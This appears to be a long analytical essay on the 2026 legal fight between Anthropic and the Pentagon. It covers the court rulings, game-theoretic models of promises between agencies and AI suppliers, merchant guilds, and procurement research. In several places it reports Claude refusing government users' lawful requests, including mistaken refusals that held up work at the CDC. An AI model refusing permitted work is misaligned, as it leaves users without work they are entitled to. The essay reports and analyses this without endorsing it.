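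The ruling does not stop the Pentagon from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic or choosing another supplier. Lin observed that the Pentagon could punish contractors by "quietly declining" to give them future work. Courts also give the government more latitude when it acts as a customer, and weigh its needs against the supplier's right to speak. Lin thought Anthropic would win under that test too, but largely because the measures went far beyond a customer's decision to stop buying. A developer that criticised the Pentagon and then lost a renewal would have a harder case, particularly if no official had boasted online about the decision.

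Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the decision gave too little weight to operational uncertainty. Thayer says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon faces a real problem when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses. The supplier's good intentions do little to help a commander whose system refuses an order. This is a sound reason for choosing another supplier, but not for the wider boycott.

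### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit considered only the § 4713 designation, which kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for the department. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They formed the majority in September.

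Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's opinion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There was also a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended", a concern that could arise even if Anthropic were neither hostile nor dishonest.

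Lin had found similar evidence much less significant, namely the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and one executive's question about an operation. The two courts disagreed partly about how much judges should trust the Pentagon's interpretation of ambiguous events.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them. It found no retaliation because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a term it considered essential, not on the company's support for regulating AI.

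Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Constantin reports that Henderson read the statute as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. Henderson thought the statute's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

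The text of § 4713 partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although it had written "adversary" in the earlier law, so an American company with no foreign ties can pose a risk under the statute. But that phrase doesn't settle which conduct counts as a risk. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and readers normally take a general word in that position to mean something similar. A published limit that the customer has accepted for two years is hard to describe as manipulation in that sense. The majority's reading is easier to defend for restrictions inside the model, since even the developer cannot predict every request the trained model will refuse.

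### Can both rulings stand?

The two results are compatible under the statutes because the definitions differ. The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, since both courts were judging decisions made by the same officials within a few days. Both courts could be right if the Pentagon would have excluded Claude from its own systems over the contract term alone, and if anger at Anthropic's public statements explains the wider ban and the boycott. That explanation fits the evidence fairly well, although Lin also found retaliation in the narrower § 3252 designation.

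The case that went against Anthropic mattered more to its work for the Pentagon. Lin suspended the measures in the California case in March, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and was unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a war. The exclusion therefore stayed in force while the Pentagon replaced Claude. Even a complete victory in September would have come after most of the classified work had moved to Anthropic's competitors.

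Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its challenge. It argues that the majority let the Pentagon act without any process beforehand and overlooked straightforward evidence of retaliation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are little evidence, and federal appeals courts grant few such petitions.

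The day after Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Supreme Court may have to settle the disagreement.

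### What a supplier now risks by refusing a term

The rulings change a developer's fear of punishment in different ways. Suppose its future dealings with the Pentagon are worth 4, as in the invented example, and accepting an objectionable clause would mean a loss of 6 because engineers would leave. If refusing loses it only the Pentagon's business, it refuses. Suppose a designation would also cost it 10 in sales to other customers. If it thinks a refusal has more than a 20 per cent chance of leading to a designation, the expected loss from refusing exceeds 6, and it accepts the clause.

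The August ruling mainly gives a developer that refuses a term less reason to fear that every federal agency will drop it, or that ordinary companies will have to choose between doing business with it and with the Pentagon. This protection is strongest when officials announce their motives, as Trump and Hegseth did. More careful officials could do much of the same damage over several years by awarding contracts to other companies, leaving a court very little evidence of their motives.

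The September ruling makes a designation more likely because it allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier after a disagreement over a term the Pentagon considers essential, at least where the model also contains restrictions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. Some may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

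A developer that signs the Pentagon's clause also faces some risk. Other developers train their models to refuse some requests too, and the majority counted such refusals as evidence of risk. If a model refused a lawful order in an operation, the Pentagon could use the September ruling against its developer, even if the developer had accepted every term. The statute would still require Hegseth to find that no milder measure would be enough, but the D.C. Circuit was deferential to such judgements in Anthropic's case. A developer deciding how cautious to make its next military model must therefore guess how the Pentagon would treat an honest refusal, and the contract may be little help.

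## What changes when several developers compete for the same agency?

In the invented example, the agency got nothing after the developer stopped cooperating, which is roughly the position of a customer with only one possible supplier. The Pentagon was nearly in that position on its classified networks until early 2026, but it now has several suppliers. An agency with a choice of suppliers loses less by breaking a promise to one of them, unless the others also refuse to deal with it.

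### A rival as the agency's fallback

Suppose that after a breach the agency would get a model worth 3 per period from a rival. Staying with the first developer is then worth only 1 more per period than leaving, the same as when the agency could fall back on an enforceable contract. With a 30 per cent turnover rate, that advantage again adds up to only about 2, and the promise fails even in calm times. With no turnover and a discount factor of 0.95, it adds up to 19, and the promise holds even in a war, when the temptation to break it is 8.

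The table shows how much the agency would lose by ending the relationship. The promise holds only if this loss is at least as large as the gain from breaking it.

| Chance each period that the understanding is discarded | No rival | Rival worth 2 | Rival worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 | 38 | 19 |
| 10% | 23.6 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

At a 30 per cent turnover rate, the developer's model has to be worth about 1.5 more per period than the rival's for the promise to hold in calm times. Altman hoped that having the best models would make the government put up with OpenAI's safety stack, but on these figures a narrow lead would not be enough.

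A developer may not know how good the agency's alternatives are, especially if the agency tests them in secret. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac 2012) studies a buyer who knows its own fallback when the supplier doesn't. If the buyer has the bargaining power, it wants to seem dependent on the supplier, because the supplier will then more readily believe promises that the buyer can later break. If the supplier has the bargaining power, the buyer wants to exaggerate its alternatives to get a better deal. Developers should therefore be wary when an official says the Pentagon needs them, and also when an official praises their possible replacements.

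Developers also compete before an agency signs a contract. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Some refusals are mistakes, like those that held up work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and competition to remove them is useful. But a refusal rate counts these mistakes together with refusals that enforce a developer's red lines. If agencies choose the model that refuses least, a developer that keeps its red lines may lose the work to one that doesn't.

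### One merchant at a time

These calculations assume that the rival doesn't care how the agency treated the first developer. Medieval merchants had a similar problem with the rulers of foreign trading cities. A ruler wanted their trade because he taxed it, but once they had arrived, he could seize their goods or save money by not protecting them, and no court could stop him. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) used a repeated game to explain why merchants responded by forming guilds, which could order their members to stay away from a city.

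Suppose a city has 100 foreign merchants. Each year it collects 10 in tax from each and spends 6 on protecting him, so it gains 4 per merchant on average. But the market is crowded, so if one merchant stays away, the others take over nearly all his business and the city loses only 0.1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, those future losses are worth 1.9 today. Leaving him unprotected saves the city 6, so it doesn't protect him. Even if two of his friends stay away as well, the city loses only about 5.7, which is still less than the 6 it saves.

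If all 100 merchants stay away, the city loses 400 a year, which is worth 7,600. Even if the guild discovers only one abuse in a hundred, the expected loss is 76, far more than the 6 the city saves. In general, with a tax of t and a protection cost of p per unit of trade, the threat of a full boycott keeps the city honest if:

p ≤ d/(1 − d) × (t − p)

This has the same form as the basic condition for keeping a promise, with the average future revenue from a merchant's trade on the right side. Without a guild, the city instead compares what it saves by cheating a merchant with the revenue it would lose if one more merchant left. That loss falls to zero as trade reaches its most valuable level, so the city can gain by cheating merchants one at a time, even though their trade as a whole is worth a great deal to it.

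### Why a boycott has to punish those who break it

During a boycott, each merchant who still trades with the city becomes more valuable to its ruler. He can offer good terms to any who return, and they can trust him to honour those terms because he badly needs the trade. But if enough merchants accept, the boycott no longer hurts him. Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, argues that guilds therefore had to punish members who broke the boycott, as well as spread news of abuses.

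The history of Bruges supports this. In 1280 German merchants and most other foreign traders left the city over its abuses and moved their business to Aardenburg. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but kept mistreating the Germans, whose local association had no power over merchants outside the city.

The German towns learned to discipline one another. When Bremen refused to join an embargo of Norway in 1284, the other towns shut its merchants out of all the German trading offices abroad. A German boycott of Bruges from 1307 to 1309 succeeded without help from other foreigners. In 1358 the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, boycotted Bruges again and threatened to expel permanently any town that disobeyed. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne refused. Bruges gave in two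 years later, and the parties wrote out its obligations "in much detail as to prevent any one-sided interpretations".

Economists and historians dispute parts of this account. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that a guild did not need to coerce its members. If it limited its membership, demanded compensation, and boycotted the city only if the ruler refused to pay, each merchant would have his own reason to take part. They also show that the need for a guild depends on how the model counts protection costs. If the city saved only the extra cost of protecting one more merchant, separate threats could work as well as a joint one.

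Dessí and Ogilvie (2004) take a more hostile view of guilds in *Social Capital and Collusion*. As von der Fehr and Harbord summarise it, guilds colluded with rulers to restrict trade and share the profits, at everyone else's expense. Greif accepts that the Hansa later crushed competing traders but thinks that guilds first helped trade to grow. That would explain why powerful rulers encouraged foreign merchants to organise, since merchants could trust a ruler they were able to punish.

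### Could AI developers form a guild?

A frontier developer is in one way better placed than a single medieval merchant, because there are so few developers that losing one matters to an agency. In early 2026, Anthropic alone supplied nearly all the frontier AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Each new supplier reduces this advantage, because the agency then loses less if any one developer leaves.

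The merchants were also defending their own goods, and they knew when they had been robbed. A developer's red line mainly protects other people, such as Americans whose movements an agency might track, and the developer may never learn that the agency has crossed it. Rival developers would be giving up revenue to punish a violation that did not harm them and that they could not confirm.

Developers have nothing like the Hansa's trading offices from which they could expel a rival, and creating something similar would be risky under American antitrust law. A company may refuse a contract term on its own, but competitors that agree to refuse it together risk breaking the law, even if their customer is a government. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave way within about two weeks.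 In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal price-fixing.

Developers defending a red line could reply that they were not asking for more money, but they could not safely rely on a good motive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because it would make buildings less safe. Neither case concerned limits on how a customer uses a product, so it is uncertain how a court would rule on red lines. Developers can more safely lobby Congress together for a law that imposes the limits on everyone.

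The public also has an interest in keeping the government supplied. The embargo of Norway worked by causing a famine, and most of the people who went hungry had presumably played no part in the attack on a German ship. If every leading developer withdrew its models during a war, soldiers and civilians could die because of a dispute over a contract clause. A group of companies strong enough to stop mass surveillance could also block uses that voters support, or raise prices. The Pentagon's objection to one supplier's veto would apply much more strongly to a joint veto.

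### OpenAI's deal

Developers had no guild in February 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic publicly shared the two disputed red lines. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). That gave the Pentagon a prospective replacement for Claude.

OpenAI said it wanted to reduce the tension between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, and it told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. These requests suggest that OpenAI was not simply trying to take a rival's business. But OpenAI gave up little by making them, and it signed its agreement without waiting for the government to grant them.

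Equal terms can keep developers from undercutting each other's limits, or they can keep developers from negotiating stricter ones. If every developer had to insist on at least OpenAI's limits, none could win work by accepting fewer. But OpenAI asked only that the terms be available to every developer, so a competitor could still accept weaker ones. The Pentagon's Emil Michael also wanted the same terms for every developer, but for him this was a reason to refuse Anthropic an exception.

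The guild model predicts that the first supplier to deal with a boycotted buyer will get an unusually good bargain. The Pentagon faced no organised boycott, but it had just banned its main AI supplier for classified work and needed another. OpenAI says it kept control of its safety stack under the deal it signed, and it obtained extra wording on surveillance three days later. Google, which signed two months after OpenAI, reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request. This difference fits the prediction, although Google may have asked for less.

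### The employees' letter

Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to get their employers to coordinate. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands together, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that its rivals would accept, a tactic they thought would fail once every company knew the others' positions.

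Better information would help a developer that wants to refuse but fears being alone, though it would not remove the temptation to sign. Suppose that two developers each get 2 if both refuse and the Pentagon accepts their limits. If only one signs, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both sign, each gets 1. A developer that knows its rival will refuse does better by signing, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If it knows its rival will sign, it also does better by signing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. It would therefore sign whatever it knew about its rival's plans, unless signing also brought a penalty of more than 1.

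Employees can impose such a penalty by leaving, whereas signing a letter only shows managers that they are unhappy. About 225 people had signed the letter when The Decoder reported on it, and Nolan put the number at nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But Nolan could name only one person who had left OpenAI over the deal, its head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski.

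In April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, arguing that harmful uses could occur on classified networks without their knowledge. The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google still signed a deal for classified work. In 2018 its staff had protested against a small contract that the company could easily give up, but by 2026 its main competitor was already working with the Pentagon.

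### The customer boycott

Customers reacted to OpenAI's deal faster than employees did. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports figures from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. On 28 February, American uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose by 295 per cent from the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude reached the top of Apple's American App Store that day, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

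These percentages make the boycott look larger than it was. ChatGPT's daily American users were down only 2 per cent on the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. Lee's figures also end on 3 March, too early to tell how many people came back.

OpenAI announced additions to its contract on 2 March. Altman wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the deal out on the Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted by SFist (2026). The boycott probably contributed to the change, but its effect can't be separated from that of the employees, lawyers and journalists who criticised the same text that weekend. The Pentagon also had to agree to the additions. It had just banned one supplier, so it had a good reason not to embarrass the next, and the new wording left it plenty of room for interpretation.

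Customer pressure led to clearer wording, but it did not undo OpenAI's deal or remove the "any lawful use" clause. The pressure came after OpenAI had signed, whereas a guild's members knew the penalty before they decided. It also works best against companies with popular consumer products, since people angry with Oracle or Nvidia have no app to delete.

### The eight agreements of May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later. Some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). In its announcements, the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay.

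Not all eight suppliers offer a substitute for Claude. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had well-known frontier models of their own, while several of the others mainly supply computing. But a few good alternatives are enough to change the calculation in the example. Michael also said that the Pentagon was using both proprietary and open-source models. Once an agency has its own copy of an open model, no developer can withdraw it, so the agency would still have a model to use even if every developer boycotted it.

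The Pentagon had sound reasons to want this variety. Michael told CNBC that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the research group Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that variety may also make staff less inclined to trust any one model too much, because they can put the same question to several and see that the answers differ.

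Competition also makes a developer's promises easier to believe. In the earlier example, a developer could win concessions worth 7 by threatening to stop its service during an operation, but would get only 2 by cooperating. Its temptation to make the threat was therefore 5, more than the 4 that future cooperation was worth to it. If the agency can quickly turn to a rival, the threat might win only 4. The temptation then falls to 2, which is less than the value of future cooperation, so the developer keeps its promise. However, having a rival available also makes the agency's promise to the developer less reliable.

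Developers have alternatives too, because the government is not a single buyer. In September, Michael reaffirmed the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned". A developer that can still sell to civilian agencies can more easily refuse the Pentagon's terms.

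### Loyalty to a few suppliers

An agency can take competition too far, because a developer with little future profit to lose has less reason to keep its promise. Suppose rivals force the developer to cut its price, so that it gains only 1 per period from cooperating, down from 2. Future cooperation is then worth about 2 to it. If it could still win concessions worth 4 by threatening to withdraw, its temptation would be 3, more than future cooperation is worth, so its promise would fail again.

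*Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty* (Board, 2011) analyzes how a buyer in the agency's position should choose repeatedly among several suppliers when whichever it chooses could exploit it. A supplier behaves well only if it expects enough profit from future orders. The buyer therefore has to share some of its gains with each new supplier, which makes starting a relationship expensive. If a newcomer would do a job for 3 less than any existing supplier, but would be trustworthy only if the buyer promised it future profits worth 5, the buyer does better to stay with a supplier it already has.

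In Board's model, the buyer does best by dividing suppliers into insiders and outsiders. It gives each job to the most suitable insider and is biased against outsiders, even when an outsider would be cheaper. For the Pentagon, this would mean sharing work among a few developers that can count on future orders. That is compatible with Michael's wish for several suppliers, but not with constant open competition. The buyer will keep to this policy only if it is patient enough, so frequent changes of leadership would weaken it.

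Loyalty in Board's sense is a remedy for opportunism by suppliers, but the cost of starting a new relationship can also protect a developer's red line. In the earlier example with a rival worth 3 and a 30 per cent turnover rate, the agency loses about 2 by ending the relationship, too little to outweigh a temptation of 3. If bringing in the rival also cost the agency 2 in the next period, for security checks, new software and retraining, the loss would rise by about 1.3 to 3.3, and the agency would keep its promise.

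This protection largely disappears once a rival's models are installed. The May agreements were meant to put several developers' models on the same classified networks, so the Pentagon would do much of the work of switching before it had a reason to switch. When it dropped Anthropic, it needed about half a year to move most of its classified work, but it may need much less time to replace the next developer that insists on a limit.

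## Does trust between buyer and supplier improve procurement?

Board's model implies that a buyer often does better by favouring suppliers it already knows than by opening every job to any supplier. Economists have tested versions of this idea on ordinary purchases, from cleaning services for American military offices to public works in Italy. The results mostly support letting buyers use what they know about suppliers, at least for complicated work. But nearly all the studies measure whether suppliers, rather than buyers, behave well.

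### Advertising Pentagon contracts more widely

US rules require military buyers to use a public website to advertise most contracts they expect to cost more than $25,000. For smaller contracts, they can invite firms they know. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) studies about 86,000 contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000 that the Army, Navy and Air Force awarded in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. A $24,000 contract and a $26,000 contract should be much alike, except that buyers advertise the larger one more often. If results change suddenly at $25,000, advertising is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

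The share of contracts that buyers advertised jumped from about 30 to 50 per cent at the threshold. Advertising brought in roughly two extra bids, compared with an average of 3.5 per contract, and lowered the winning price by 6 per cent. But among firms with enough contracts to compare, it also added 7.6 percentage points to the share of contracts that ran over budget, which was normally about 10 per cent. It added 5 points to the share that finished late, although that estimate is less certain.

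Most of the damage came from a change in which firms won. When Carril and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, the rise in overruns shrank to 2.2 points and the rise in delays disappeared. Facing more rivals did not seem to make firms cut corners. Advertising attracted distant firms that bid low and performed badly, and buyers had to accept the lowest adequate bid. Buyers had apparently known which firms not to invite, which shows the value of knowing one's suppliers. That is slightly different from the value of a relational contract, because a buyer can learn that a firm is competent even if the two never expect to deal again.

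The results also depend on what the Pentagon is buying. Carril and colleagues treated a type of purchase as complex if small contracts for it tended to run over budget. By this measure, fuel and lumber are simple, while medical services and housekeeping are complex. Overruns and delays clearly increased only in the most complex quarter of purchases. In the economists' model of the whole market, wider advertising lowers the final cost of simple purchases but raises it for complex ones. A rule requiring less advertising for complex purchases would save about 1.5 per cent, or $104 million a year.

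The study leaves out research and development and major weapons, and it measures performance only by cost and punctuality. Those measures are reasonable for a $30,000 cleaning contract, but a language model could be delivered on time and on budget and still give analysts bad answers.

### Freedom to choose bidders in Italy

In Italy, public buyers had to hold an open auction for public works above a certain value, which was €300,000 in the early 2000s, but could more easily restrict the bidding below it. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2016), in *The effect of discretion on procurement performance*, compared works on either side of this threshold. They found that discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but did not worsen the results and may have improved them.

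Just below the threshold, buyers used the more discretionary procedure about 13 percentage points more often. The share of contracts that went to a firm with another recent win from the same buyer was about 5 points higher, against an average of roughly 10 per cent. So discretion led to more repeated dealing, which a relational contract needs. The evidence that it did no harm is weaker, because the estimates for delays and costs are very imprecise. They are consistent with discretion either shortening the average job by months or adding two months of delay.

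Buyers can also choose which side of a threshold they are on. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found in *Procurement with Manipulation* that many Italian administrations set the value of works just below the limit to keep their discretion. Only those run by appointed officials did this. Differences between contracts on either side of the limit may therefore partly reflect the kind of office that awarded them. Carril and colleagues found some of the same behaviour at the Pentagon, but their results changed little when they allowed for it.

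### Scoring past performance in Rome

A buyer can use written records, rather than its officials' memories, to reward good suppliers. Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water around Rome, began keeping detailed records after several fatal accidents among workers on its electricity grid. From October 2007, its engineers inspected contractors' sites against 136 safety and quality requirements. Acea then announced that future auctions would base 75 per cent of the score on price and 25 per cent on a firm's inspection record.

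*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) followed the inspections for ten years. Before the announcement, contractors met 25 per cent of the requirements that the engineers checked. After the announcement, but before Acea held its first auction under the new rules, they met more than 80 per cent, and from then on they met about 90 per cent. Nearly all the contractors improved. As in the repeated game, they behaved better because they expected to be rewarded later.

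Contractors improved most on the requirements that counted most towards the score, which suggests that they were partly aiming to raise their scores. But blackouts also became rarer and shorter relative to comparable utilities, so actual service improved too. Acea's water service, which the reform did not cover, changed little.

Acea's costs did not rise, even though careful work is normally more expensive. Andreyanov and colleagues explain this with a model in which the new scoring lets careful but expensive firms compete with cheap, careless ones. Both kinds of firm then have to bid more aggressively, and the winner's profit falls by about 12 per cent. The researchers value the safety gains at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year and the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million. Acea eventually abandoned the scoring because the contractors opposed it.

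The study covers only one company, Acea, which could send an engineer to inspect a trench or a cable. It also shows that a buyer can give contractors a reason to behave well without much personal trust. A contractor only had to believe that the inspection score would count in the next auction, not that Acea's managers were honourable or grateful.

### What is the future worth?

Ricard Gil and Justin Marion tested more directly whether firms care about future business, using highway repair contracts in California. According to *Relational Contracts*, a review of the evidence by Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), they found that contractors bid more aggressively when the authorities had announced more future projects. A history of work between a contractor and its subcontractors went with lower bids, but only where plenty of work lay ahead.

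Contractors choose their subcontractors, so the firms that stay together may simply be the ones that work well together. That would explain why old partners submit lower bids, but not why their advantage depends on how much future work is expected. Relational contract theory explains both, because a subcontractor has little reason to do a favour for a contractor it won't work with again.

The value of a relationship is much harder to measure, because researchers rarely see what a party could have gained by breaking its word. Macchiavello and Morjaria could see this in the Kenyan rose trade. Growers sell roses directly to foreign buyers under informal agreements, but they can also send them to a flower auction in the Netherlands, where prices just before Valentine's Day are about 40 per cent higher than in an average week.

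Suppose a grower has promised a buyer 100 boxes of roses at $10 each, and the auction price rises to $14. The grower could gain $400 by selling at the auction. The buyer could gain $1,000 by taking the roses and refusing to pay, perhaps claiming that they had arrived wilted. These gains add up to $1,400, which is what the roses would fetch at the auction. If both sides keep their promises, their future dealings must be worth at least that much to the two of them together.

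Using this method on actual shipments, Macchiavello and Morjaria estimated that the average relationship was worth nearly four weeks of its normal trade. That is substantial compared with what it costs a grower to start exporting, but a large enough gain from breaking the agreement would exceed it.

Coffee exporters sometimes face such a temptation. Macchiavello and Arthur Blouin studied 800 advance sales by more than 300 exporters in 21 developing countries. Some contracts fixed the price, while others tied it to the world price. When the world price jumped unexpectedly, exporters with fixed-price contracts could make more money by defaulting and selling elsewhere, but those whose price followed the market could not. Defaults rose after such jumps only under the fixed-price contracts. Macchiavello and Blouin estimate that about half of all defaults were deliberate, rather than caused by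 a bad harvest or a shortage of cash.

The coffee exporters resemble the agency in the invented example, which keeps its promise in calm times and breaks it in a war. Rose growers can plan their promises around Valentine's Day, but nobody can predict when a war will start, so an agency has to keep its promise despite a temptation to break it that neither side foresaw.

Kenya's rose trade also helps to separate the two meanings of trust. When violence after the 2007 election prevented some growers from harvesting all their flowers, they had to decide which buyers to disappoint. They gave priority to buyers they had supplied for a moderate length of time. If they had considered only the value of future business, they would have served their oldest customers first, because those relationships were worth the most. Macchiavello and Morjaria think the growers were still trying to prove their reliability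 to the buyers they favored and had nothing left to prove to the oldest ones. An agency that relies on a developer's reputation might likewise find that being the developer's oldest customer doesn't put it first when computing capacity is short.

A buyer can build trust with a supplier and still make it compete. Giacomo Calzolari and co-authors surveyed relationships between German carmakers and their suppliers. Where trust was higher, suppliers invested more in parts for that carmaker, and the carmaker tended to invite more firms to compete. Perhaps a supplier that expects fair treatment will enter a contest it might lose. It is unclear whether trust caused the investment, because a supplier that invests heavily and delivers good parts will also earn trust. Still, the finding weakens the argument that the Pentagon must choose between having several AI suppliers and having good relations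 with them.

### Favouritism and corruption

Public buyers have rigid rules partly because officials who are free to reward a reliable supplier can also reward a friend. The Italian finding that discretion helps the same firms win again could reflect either reliability or favouritism. Coviello and colleagues tried to separate the two by accounting for local corruption, civic habits and court efficiency, and the effects of discretion remained. That is reassuring, but regional measures are weak evidence of whether a particular official was honest.

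Francesco Decarolis, Raymond Fisman and two co-authors used records of Italian investigations to study corruption more directly. They concluded that Italy uses discretion too little, because the potential benefits of discretion are large and the increase in corruption is modest. However, investigators miss some corruption, and the best-connected firms may be the hardest to catch. Ferenc Szucs found a worse outcome in Hungary. When the government gave public agencies more freedom over how they awarded contracts, the agencies used it to avoid competition, paid higher prices and chose less productive firms.

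The estimates for the Pentagon fall in between. In the model by Carril and colleagues, buyers prefer local firms even after allowing for price and performance. They valued a 10-point increase in the chance that a local firm would win as much as a price cut of about 4.6 per cent. The economists do not try to explain the preference, which could reflect "anything from convenience to path dependence to corruption". In their simulations, letting buyers decide whether to advertise worked better than always or never advertising, but only for purchases of medium complexity.

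Buyers in the same model cared far more about the initial price than about later overruns, possibly because in some agencies the staff who award a contract do not manage it afterwards. Even an honest official can therefore use discretion badly if someone else has to handle the overruns.

Close supervision also has drawbacks. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which giving procurement officers more authority over buying generic goods cut prices by 9 per cent without lowering quality. Officers had been losing time waiting for monitors to approve their purchases. Financial rewards for officers achieved little, except where the monitor approved purchases quickly.

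Together, the studies suggest giving officials discretion over complex purchases and keeping a record of how they use it. Acea, for example, combined its scoring with rotation and random selection to make bribery harder. Such safeguards are more difficult to apply to classified AI work, where losing bidders, journalists and most auditors cannot examine the result.

Political favouritism and retaliation may also be greater risks than bribery when the suppliers are a few famous companies. An official could reward a developer for political loyalty, or punish it for criticism, as the August ruling found in Anthropic's case, without taking any money. The statistical studies would probably miss this if the favoured company delivered a good model at a fair price.

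### What AI companies thought of the Pentagon

The evidence closest to military AI is a survey of companies in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023). Bowne invited 370 American firms whose AI products might be useful for defence, and people at 111 of them responded, most of them senior executives. Bowne also interviewed 15 of these respondents. The table shows the responses to six statements, in rounded percentages.

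| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon is an attractive customer | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| We trust the Pentagon to use AI ethically | 76 | 15 | 8 |
| We are comfortable that it may use our product for lethal purposes | 65 | 25 | 11 |
| Working for the Pentagon will damage our image | 9 | 14 | 77 |
| Its contracting process is transparent | 27 | 14 | 59 |
| Its terms and conditions are easy to understand | 16 | 13 | 71 |

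These firms had far fewer objections to the Pentagon's ethics than to its paperwork. No interviewee described military use of AI as an absolute reason to refuse a contract, though several from start-ups said their firms would not supply technology for lethal purposes, even with a human in control. Others distinguished between selling a general product, such as translation software, and building something specifically for combat. The interviewees talked most about losing control of their intellectual property.

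Several interviewees were reassured that the law of armed conflict binds the Pentagon, whereas a commercial customer's ethical principles may be voluntary. An "any lawful use" clause rests on similar reasoning. Other interviewees worried that lethal uses would drive away commercial customers.

The interviews also show how hard it can be to build a working relationship. Every firm in the survey considered it important to work with the people who would use its product. One chief executive was used to talking to customers every week or two, but could meet the Pentagon's staff only once a month. Another pointed out that the office that buys a product is often separate from the one that uses it, and that the two don't always talk.

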